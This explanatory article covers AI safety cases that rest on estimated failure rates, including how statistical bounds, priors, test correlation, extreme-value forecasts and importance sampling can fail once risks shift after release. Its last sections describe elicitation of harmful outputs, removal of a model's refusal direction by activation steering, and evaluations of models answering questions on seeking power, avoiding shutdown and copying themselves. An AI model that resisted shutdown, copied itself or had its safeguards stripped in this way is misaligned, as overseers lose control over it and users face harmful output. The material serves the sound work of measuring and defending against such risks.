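# AI safety cases that rest on estimated failure rates when the risks change after release

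## What a safety case claims and where failure rates enter

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to build, license or release the system, and a reviewer examines it before it goes to the people who decide. For an AI model or a service built on one, the evidence often includes a number, either the rate of failures in tests or the probability of some very bad outcome estimated from past data. The developer then has to argue that the number will still hold after release. Even if it was correct at the end of testing, it may be wrong a month later, because users, tools, attackers and the model itself can all change.

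*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following specific design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, which critics said gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases later spread to defence, aerospace and automated vehicles. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility. AI developers have turned to safety cases recently. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before training of the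 most capable models continues.

Despite the spread of safety cases, Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues repeat an old warning from safety engineers about "paper safety", meaning a document that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion. A precise-looking failure rate makes this misuse easier, because a reader can check the arithmetic without asking where the test runs came from.

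### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard breakdown of safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as that a model lacks a certain harmful capability. Evidence, such as test results, evaluations and simulations, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

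A developer might claim that a support chatbot discloses private data in fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000. A log of test conversations is evidence for this claim, but the developer must also argue that the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have, that whoever marked them would have noticed a disclosure, and that the chatbot on sale is the one that was tested. Developers can omit this argument without noticing. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case template for placing evidence directly beneath a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

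Buhl and colleagues also require a safety case to define its objective (what "safe enough" means) and its scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid). The scope should specify the system, its intended use, and which later changes call for a new safety case. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The claim must also be about an outcome. A company's use of the best available testing methods may serve as evidence, but it is not a claim of safety because it only describes the company's process.

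A measured failure rate is only one kind of support for a safety case. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for the most capable models to rest mainly on inability, meaning evaluations that indicate the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They think later cases may have to rely on measures that contain a capable model or on reasons to trust its behaviour. These arguments can be largely qualitative, with no fitted failure rate.

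### An invented agent service

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Each run is one task, from the customer's request to the end of the agent's work. Before release, the company tests the agent on 100,000 runs and sees no serious failures. It expects 10 million runs a month after release. Its safety case allows a serious failure in at most 1 run in 10,000.

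Customers would get through 100,000 runs in a little over seven hours, so the whole test campaign amounts to less than a working day of real use. The limit of 1 in 10,000 also looks different at this volume:

10,000,000 runs a month × 1/10,000 = 1,000 serious failures a month.

If the test runs are independent and come from the same conditions as real use, the clean record puts the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, which is well under the limit. Most of the company's argument will have to be about whether those two assumptions hold.

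### From failure rate to expected failures

A failure rate is the probability of a serious failure per run, query or hour, under stated conditions. The conditions belong to the definition. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the rate for a system that handles separate requests as a sum, which in simpler notation is:

failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x), over all situations x.

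Here P(x) is the probability that situation x comes up in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails seriously in that situation and 0 otherwise. For a model that may respond differently to the same request each time, F(x) is instead the probability of a serious failure in that situation. A close equivalent for image classifiers is the probability of misclassification per input, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) derives upper bounds on it.

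The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile, the distribution of situations the system meets in real use. (Both papers cite a 1993 article by J. D. Musa for the idea.) The same system can therefore have different failure rates for two groups of users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If everything short of a full score counts as failure, the model fails about 13% of the time when users send nine easier tasks for every harder one, and about 41% of the time when the mix is reversed. Those mixes are hypothetical, but any developer who quotes a single failure rate has assumed some mix, whether or not the safety case states it.

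A count of known faults does not give a failure rate either. Zhao recalls a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each became active, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that becomes active every five years lowers it by 0.2. Similarly, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is a good way to find faults, but the share of attacks that succeed is not the share of ordinary runs that will fail. To estimate the second from the first, testers would need to know how often they tried each kind of case compared with users, and reweight the results accordingly. The estimate still would not cover kinds of use they never tried.

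Exposure is how much a system is used, measured in runs, users or hours, together with how much harm each unit of use can do. An agent that issues refunds on its own exposes its users to more harm than one that drafts emails for a person to check, even if both run and fail equally often. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of runs gives the expected number of failures, which the developer compares with what the safety case allows.

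That allowance comes from the ceiling, the highest failure rate the safety case permits. In the invented service, the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 runs, which allows 1,000 failures a month at 10 million runs. If use grows to 20 million runs a month, a failure rate exactly at the ceiling means 2,000 failures. The claim about the rate is still true, but the expected harm has doubled. It seems sensible for a safety case to state the volume of use for which the developer chose the ceiling, so that growth alone can prompt a review.

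Zhao gives a fuller example of a ceiling, also with hypothetical numbers. A chatbot for billing disputes is acceptable only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of severe failures per conversation is below 2.5%. This bound adds an allowance for limited data to the estimated rate, and is calculated so that it would exceed the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and a bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above the ceiling, the evidence does not support release, even though the estimate is below the ceiling and the true rate may be too.

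A ceiling can cover something other than a single run, such as a year of operation. Developers of automated vehicles commonly aim for a car at least as safe as a human driver. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective for a very capable AI system under which the risk is unacceptable if the system's probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches 1 in 10 million per year.

An event of that sort is a tail event, an outcome so rare or extreme that the data contain few or no examples of it. If the invented service had to meet that yearly limit over its 120 million runs a year, the probability per run could be at most about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. A test campaign of 100,000 runs, or even one a thousand times longer, would provide almost no information about a probability that small. Whether an event is a tail event also depends on the data. The company has seen no serious failure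 of any kind, so even the ordinary failures that its ceiling allows, 1,000 a month, are tail events relative to its test record.

The last term, stationary, describes a process whose probability distribution does not change over time. Requests to a tax-advice chatbot are unlikely to be stationary over a year, since people ask different questions before and after a filing deadline. The chatbot's behaviour may not be stationary either. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model owned by another company, which can update it without notice. Classical safety cases assumed that the approved design would stay the same until the next planned change. An estimate from past runs applies to future runs only if the process is stationary, or if someone can say how much its distribution might change.

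### Two kinds of doubt

A reviewer can accept every test result in the log and still doubt the failure rate. Even if the rate is fixed, the developer may have seen too few runs to know it precisely. Or the rate in use may no longer match the one measured in testing.

More testing fixes a shortage of data. If the invented company ran a million tests and again saw no serious failure, it could rule out failure rates ten times lower than it can with 100,000. The extra tests take time and computing, and the company can estimate in advance how much of each it needs.

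When the failure rate changes after release, more testing under the old conditions does not correct the estimate. Suppose that two months after release the company connects its agent to customers' payment systems. Payment tasks soon make up 1% of runs, and the agent fails seriously in 1 of every 50 of them. These failures alone amount to 1 in 5,000 of all runs, or 2,000 a month, which is twice what the safety case allows. The original 100,000 test runs included no payment tasks, and neither would ten million more under the old conditions. Those extra runs would give the company a very precise estimate of a rate that no longer applied. As Zhao notes more generally, more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not by themselves correct an operational profile that fails to represent real use.

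In the formula, the new tool changed P(x) by giving weight to situations that had none before. An update to the underlying model would change F(x) while customers kept asking for the same things. The procedure for deciding what counts as a failure can also change, for example when a company replaces human reviewers with an automated judge. The measured failure rate may then change while the true rate stays the same, or the true rate may rise undetected. Zhao wants assessors to distinguish these changes because each invalidates a different part of the assessment.

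Test conditions can differ from real use even on the day of release. For example, testers may write tidy requests in English when no real user will, so the failure rate they measure may already be wrong at release. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists how to link probabilities measured on datasets to those in the real environment as an open challenge.

A developer needs different evidence to account for a change in the failure rate. It can test under the new conditions, justify a limit on how far the rate could have moved, or monitor the rate in live use. The developer can test payment tasks, for example, only once it knows they are coming. A limit on the change is itself an assumption about the future, and reviewers may disagree widely about it. Live monitoring relies least on foresight, but it detects failures only after they have affected customers.

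## Estimating a failure rate from test runs

The hypothetical company recorded no failures in its test runs, so dividing failures by runs gives a failure rate of zero, which is not credible for an AI agent. For its safety case, the company needs to calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure rate from those failure-free runs.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose the agent has the same probability p of a serious failure on every run, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the others. A single run then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record has dropped to 5%:

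(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100,000 runs this gives the 3 in 100,000 quoted earlier, or up to 300 serious failures a month, which is less than a third of the ceiling.

The company ran more tests than it needed, since about 30,000 runs without a failure would have brought the bound down to the ceiling. If the agent had failed four times in the 100,000 runs, the same method would give a bound of about 9.2 in 100,000, which is still just under the ceiling, but a fifth failure would put it above the ceiling.

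The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the bound, although readers often confuse the two. An agent that passes every test can also have a fair number of failures in use. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, an agent would fail seriously about 100 times a month but still have a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 tests.

### How much depends on the prior

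An assessor needs Bayesian statistics to say how probable it is that the failure rate lies below some value. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses what they believed before the tests. They then use Bayes' theorem to reweight each rate by how likely the observed results would be at that rate. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

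Assessors often choose a prior from the beta family, a set of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. The arithmetic is easy because n clean runs turn a Beta(a, b) prior into a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 100,000 clean runs, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 100,000, almost the same as the classical bound. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight close to 0 and close to 1 and gives about 1.9 in 100,000, so the company could lower its bound by more than a third by switching priors, without running another test.

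A test campaign with no failures does little to settle which prior is right. It is strong evidence against high failure rates, but it barely distinguishes between low ones. An agent that fails once in a million runs would pass the whole campaign 90% of the time, and one that fails once in a billion would pass 99.99% of the time. An assessor who considers one of those two rates more likely than the other is therefore relying almost entirely on the prior.

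Assessors who agree on the average failure rate before testing can still reach very different bounds afterward. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, set out three beta priors that all have a mean of 1 failure in 10,000 but differ in how widely they spread belief around it. Updating each prior on the company's clean record gives 95% bounds of about 4.0, 2.7 and 0.6 in 100,000, nearly a sevenfold range.

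Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object to choosing a prior because it is plausible or mathematically convenient. An assessor who has to specify a complete distribution will usually assume more than they know. The extra assumptions may do no harm when the data include plenty of failures, but when there are few or none, they can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic.

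### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference starts with the least favourable prior that agrees with what the assessor can justify, then updates it on test data. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea, and later researchers have extended it to many kinds of claim.

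The assessor first states only the part of the prior that evidence supports. For the hypothetical service, this might be 50% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the goal the engineers set. The assessor doesn't specify how belief is distributed on either side of that goal.

Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. Each would give its own posterior confidence that the rate is below the ceiling, and the method looks for the lowest. After a clean record, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. The favourable half of the belief sits exactly at the goal, where good rates make a clean record least likely. The unfavourable half sits just above the ceiling, where bad rates make a clean record most likely. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, ε is the goal and p is the ceiling, then:

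lowest confidence = θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> ÷ [θ(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>].

For the invented service, (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> is about 0.37 and (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is about 0.000045. The lowest confidence that the agent meets its ceiling is then 99.99%. It would still be 99.9% if the assessor had only 10% confidence in the goal.

The assessor can also fix the confidence at 95% and solve the same formula for an upper bound on p. The table compares the results with the earlier ones, all for 100,000 independent runs without a failure.

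| Method | Belief before testing | 95% upper bound per 100,000 runs | Failures a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None stated | 3.0 | 300 |
| Uniform prior | Every rate equally likely | 3.0 | 300 |
| Jeffreys prior | More weight near 0 and 1 | 1.9 | 190 |
| Conservative | 90% confident of meeting the goal | 1.7 | 170 |
| Conservative | 50% confident of meeting the goal | 3.9 | 390 |
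| Conservative | 10% confident of meeting the goal | 6.1 | 610 |

Every bound is below the ceiling of 10 in 100,000, so the choice of method does not affect this company's decision. It would if the ceiling were 3 in 100,000.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to autonomous vehicles and compare it with *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation. American drivers in 2013 had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To claim with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle is at least as safe, the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues assume a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the vehicle meets this goal needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

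To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction of them turned out to have no safety faults. They also point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A company with a new kind of AI agent may have neither kind of evidence, in which case it has no good reason to claim the lower mileage or its equivalent.

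An assessor using this method also cannot claim a bound on the failure rate below the engineers' goal, however many test runs finish without a failure, because the partial prior above gives no reason to believe the rate is lower than that goal.

The most pessimistic prior for one question may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the company wants the expected number of failures a month, and its assessor is 50% confident in the goal. The two-point prior that minimises confidence in the ceiling gives about 100 failures. The prior that maximises the expected number puts its unfavourable half at a failure rate of about 2.3 in 100,000 and gives about 128. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind always make the result too optimistic.

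Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for another quantity, the probability that software won't fail in its next m uses. This standard is hard to meet when the software is used heavily. Under a uniform prior, 100,000 clean runs give the invented agent a 50% chance of no failures in the next 100,000 runs, and about a 1% chance of none in its first month.

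Salako and Muhammad's examples show how much a full prior can add to an assessor's confidence unnoticed. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and anything higher). Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 clean tests.

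They also allow for failures during testing. One failure raises the two requirements to 9,229 and 52,320 tests. If the assessor has justified probabilities for only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability to zero, and no number of later successes raises it again. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

When developers find a fault, they usually fix it and may then want to restart the count of test runs from zero. Salako and Muhammad repeat Littlewood and Wright's 1997 advice that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

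### When test runs are not independent

These bounds all assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the company's testers wrote 1,000 scenarios and ran each 100 times with small changes in wording. If the agent's success depends on the scenario and hardly at all on the wording, each group of 100 passes or fails together. The company then has 1,000 independent results instead of 100,000, and its bound is 3 in 1,000. That would allow 30,000 serious failures a month, thirty times the ceiling.

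Tests within most groups will be less alike than that. As a rough guide, survey statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the 100,000 runs count as about 9,200 independent runs, and the bound is 3.3 in 10,000. The correlation has to be about 0.02 or less for the bound to stay under the ceiling. The company can't estimate the correlation from a record without failures. It could measure how minor failures cluster and assume that serious ones cluster the same way, but this is a guess.

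A fault in the test can produce a pass on every run, for example if the test cases are too easy or whoever marks the results overlooks failures. Salako and Zhao model such possibilities with two numbers, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one did. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every result repeats the first, so the system passes all its tests with probability 1 − x, however many there are.

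The target is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. A demand is an occasion on which the safety system has to act. If λ is 1, a system slightly worse than this target has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test. If the tests are independent, it would pass 100,000 in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts.

An assessor cannot rule out positive correlation between tests just by running more of them. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who see a 5% chance of such correlation. At first, the assessors' worst-case confidence closely follows the standard calculation, which assumes that tests are independent. As tests without failures accumulate, their worst-case confidence grows more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero, while confidence under the standard calculation approaches certainty. Salako and Zhao therefore conclude that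 assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give figures for a nuclear protection system that has passed 100,000 tests, the same number as the invented agent. If the tests are independent and the system might contain no faults at all, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7 in 100,000. If the assessor can claim only a goal of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If, in this second case, the assessor also has a 0.35% prior belief that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises about 2,000-fold, to one failure in every ten demands.

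The assessor is initially 70% confident that the system meets its goal. A system exactly at the goal passes 100,000 independent tests 37% of the time, so this explanation of a clean record has a weight of 0.7 × 0.37, or about 0.26. A test that never detects anything produces a clean record every time, so the weight of that explanation stays at 0.0035. The probability that the test detects nothing therefore rises from 0.35% to about 1.3%, which is more than the 1% of doubt that a claim with 99% confidence allows.

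At 95% confidence, the same suspicion raises the bound only from about 3.1 to 3.4 in 100,000. The result therefore matters for claims at very high confidence, or when the doubts are larger. In this example, a prior suspicion above roughly 1.4% would invalidate the 95% claim too.

More clean runs would make the problem worse. A system whose failure rate exactly met the goal would pass a million independent tests only once in about 22,000 attempts, so an assessor who saw that record would have to suspect the test. The system could also be much better than its goal. Salako and Zhao agree that this possibility supports the claim if the assessor can justify some belief that the software has no faults, as may be possible for a simple protection system. They do not think that belief can be justified for the machine-learning software in autonomous vehicles, and it seems no more plausible for an AI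 agent.

A few failures among the successes can help the assessor by ruling out perfect correlation between the tests. Perfectly correlated tests would have produced only successes or only failures. An agent's developer could get some of this benefit by planting known failures in the test log and checking that the markers catch them.

The model is limited because it makes each result depend only on the one before it and keeps the strength of that dependence fixed. It is still useful for checking how sensitive a bound is to the assumption of independence.

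### Rates too low to test

About 30,000 independent runs without a failure would be enough to support the invented service's ceiling. The number of such runs needed is about 3 divided by the target failure rate, so a target a thousand times lower needs a thousand times as many runs. To show by testing alone that the service meets the yearly limit described earlier, 1 in 10 million for mass-casualty events, the company would need about 30 million years at full volume without such an event.

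Two papers made this argument about ordinary software. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that some systems need reliability so high that no feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached the same conclusion for life-critical software and found that models of how reliability grows as developers remove faults do not avoid the problem.

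The amount of testing required grows quickly, as in the case of autonomous vehicles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. Showing that autonomous vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers, with some fatalities along the way, takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method. With 43 fatalities on record, the conservative method of Zhao and colleagues requires about 79 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence in the design goal. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the developer Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, though simulated miles count as evidence only as far as one trusts the simulator.

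The company could add a second model to check the agent's work. If each fails in 1 run in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail together in only 1 run in 100 million. Butler and Finelli criticised the assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program, because experiments cannot justify it at such low rates. To confirm the combined figure directly, the company would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure, or thirty months of full use.

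Testers can also count events that are more common than the harm itself. For autonomous vehicles, they record disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the system. Disengagements happen far more often than serious accidents, and many are near misses that engineers can learn from. Zhao and colleagues argue against using the disengagement rate to measure safety, because it also depends on how well the human supervises. As the system improves, the supervisor may pay less attention and intervene less often when needed. Extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from the worst recorded outcomes to worse ones, also require assumptions.

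Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest", which is compatible with Ashmore's view and also describes the invented service's ceiling. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

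Developers can defend a stronger reliability claim if they also have other evidence, such as formal verification, the record of similar systems, or a simple mechanism that blocks the most harmful actions. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining such sources helps but is not enough to show that a system meets the most demanding targets. An assessor might be 90% confident, based on the hypothetical agent's design, that it meets the limit on mass-casualty events. After 100,000 failure-free runs, that confidence would still be 90%, because the agent would almost certainly have produced the same record even if its failure rate were a thousand times the limit.

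## Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in tests

A pass/fail record doesn't distinguish a run that nearly failed from one that was never close to failing. Developers can learn more from each test by measuring something continuous, such as how likely the model is to fail on a particular query, and extrapolating to cases worse than any they saw. They can also test risky cases more often than users would encounter them, or study the model's internals for signs of failures that nobody has triggered. Each method relies on an assumption in place of observed failures, and the resulting estimate can depend more on that assumption than on the data.

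### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will almost certainly pass a single test. If testers measure the probability, they can tell this query apart from one that fails once in a billion attempts.

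Much of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go in a much larger set of queries:

1. Draw a sample of evaluation queries, for example 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and find the survival probability of each, meaning the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, this is 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
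4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, log S = aψ + b, where S is the survival probability.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Suppose the invented company measures 1,000 queries and, for simplicity, draws its line through two points instead of ten. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by a third. The forecast for the worst query is 4.6% among 10,000 queries, 13% among 100,000, and 40% among the 10 million queries in a full month.

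The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen level. In this example, about 1 query in 47 million would fail more often than not, so the company would receive one roughly every five months. Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. This risk can be high even if no single query is very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

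### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models from 2024, and on their base models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

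The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline. That baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with evaluation sets of 100 queries to 1.3 with sets of 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

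In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one particular sentence containing the harmful information, because the researchers could calculate its probability with little compute. A model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled each query 100 to 500 times and checked the answers for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%.

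They also tested a setting without deliberate misuse, using questions and prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The same model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that gave it jobs such as sales or medical assistant. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18, when no prompt in the evaluation set had yet pushed the model above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

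None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The invented company would need to extrapolate by a factor of 10,000, from 1,000 measured queries to one month of use. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger factors, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries.

### How the answer depends on the shape parameter

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind this method, partly justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distribution. The families differ in their shape parameter, which sets how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. If it is negative, outcomes have a hard upper limit. If it is zero (the Gumbel case), the probability falls exponentially, and if it is positive, the probability falls more slowly than that.

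Jones and colleagues assume a shape of zero for their scores, by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which error falls predictably as developers add computing power. Trying more queries is also a kind of search, so the worst result found might change in a similarly predictable way. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't establish it, and the paper lists testing the fit of the other families as future work.

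A wrong shape can change the answer by a factor of a million. Suppose the invented company gives each run a numerical risk score, 1% of runs score above some threshold, and a serious failure means exceeding the threshold by 20. If ξ is the shape and σ is the scale, which sets how far scores typically spread above the threshold, the standard formula is:

probability of exceeding the threshold by y = 0.01 × (1 + ξy/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>.

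When the shape is zero, the last factor becomes e<sup>−y/σ</sup>. The table uses a scale of 1. Its middle columns give the expected results if the company scores 1,000 runs and ten of them exceed the threshold.

| Shape | Of ten high scores, number more than 1 above the threshold | Number more than 3 above | Probability per run of exceeding it by 20 | Serious failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
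| 0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2 in 100 billion | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3 in a million | 32 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4 in 100,000 | about 410 |

All three probabilities are below the company's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If the ceiling were 1 in a million, the service would pass easily at a shape of zero and fail at the other two.

The company cannot tell from ten high scores which row is right. The expected counts differ by less than one run, and the observed counts vary by more than that through chance alone. The company also has to estimate the scale from the same ten scores, and a slightly larger scale can look like a heavier tail. The standard error of an estimated shape is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of scores above the threshold. With ten scores and a true shape of zero, this is about 0.32, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6.

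If the company scored all 100,000 test runs, it would have about 1,000 high scores and an interval of about ±0.06 for the shape, enough to separate 0 from 0.2. But a shape of 0.06 instead of 0 still raises the probability in the table about a thousandfold, to 2 in 100 million. The company could lower the threshold to get more scores, but it would then be fitting the tail to more ordinary runs, which may follow a different pattern.

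The company's earlier forecast has the same weakness. The straight line puts the worst query in a month at 40%, but a curve through the same two points gives 99% with a shape of 0.2 and 8% with a shape of −0.2. A cautious assessor could report the worst tail among the distributions they are unwilling to rule out (the ambiguity set), but would first have to justify the limits of that set.

### Sampling the risky cases more often

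Importance sampling avoids some of this extrapolation by producing actual failures. Testers sample risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then weight each result by the case's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's runs involves deleting customer files. The company runs a test of 1,000 runs and makes half of them this type, so each of these gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If the agent fails seriously in 5 of these 500 runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the company would need about 100,000 runs to expect one such failure.

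A single failure among the ordinary runs would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate 200-fold. The method is correct on average over many repeated tests, but if serious failures happen where testers rarely look, most tests will miss them and give an estimate that is far too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling over a model's answers to estimate the probability that it will answer a fixed request harmfully. To see harmful answers more often, they build an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs. They find the direction associated with refusing by comparing the model's average signals on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove that direction from the signals.

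They then draw k answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks each as harmful or not. The estimate is:

(1/k) × Σ [P<sub>original</sub>(answer) ÷ P<sub>unsafe</sub>(answer)] × H(answer),

where H is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

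They tested five open models of modest size on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training). Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely answer. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling matched the probabilities from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, with a larger reduction in the number of answers needed where the behaviour was rarer.

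The comparison with brute-force sampling is least reliable for the rarest behaviour. One harmful answer in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison, and some of their estimates, as low as 5 in a trillion, are too small for brute-force sampling to check. The judge can also make mistakes. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from another developer won't have.

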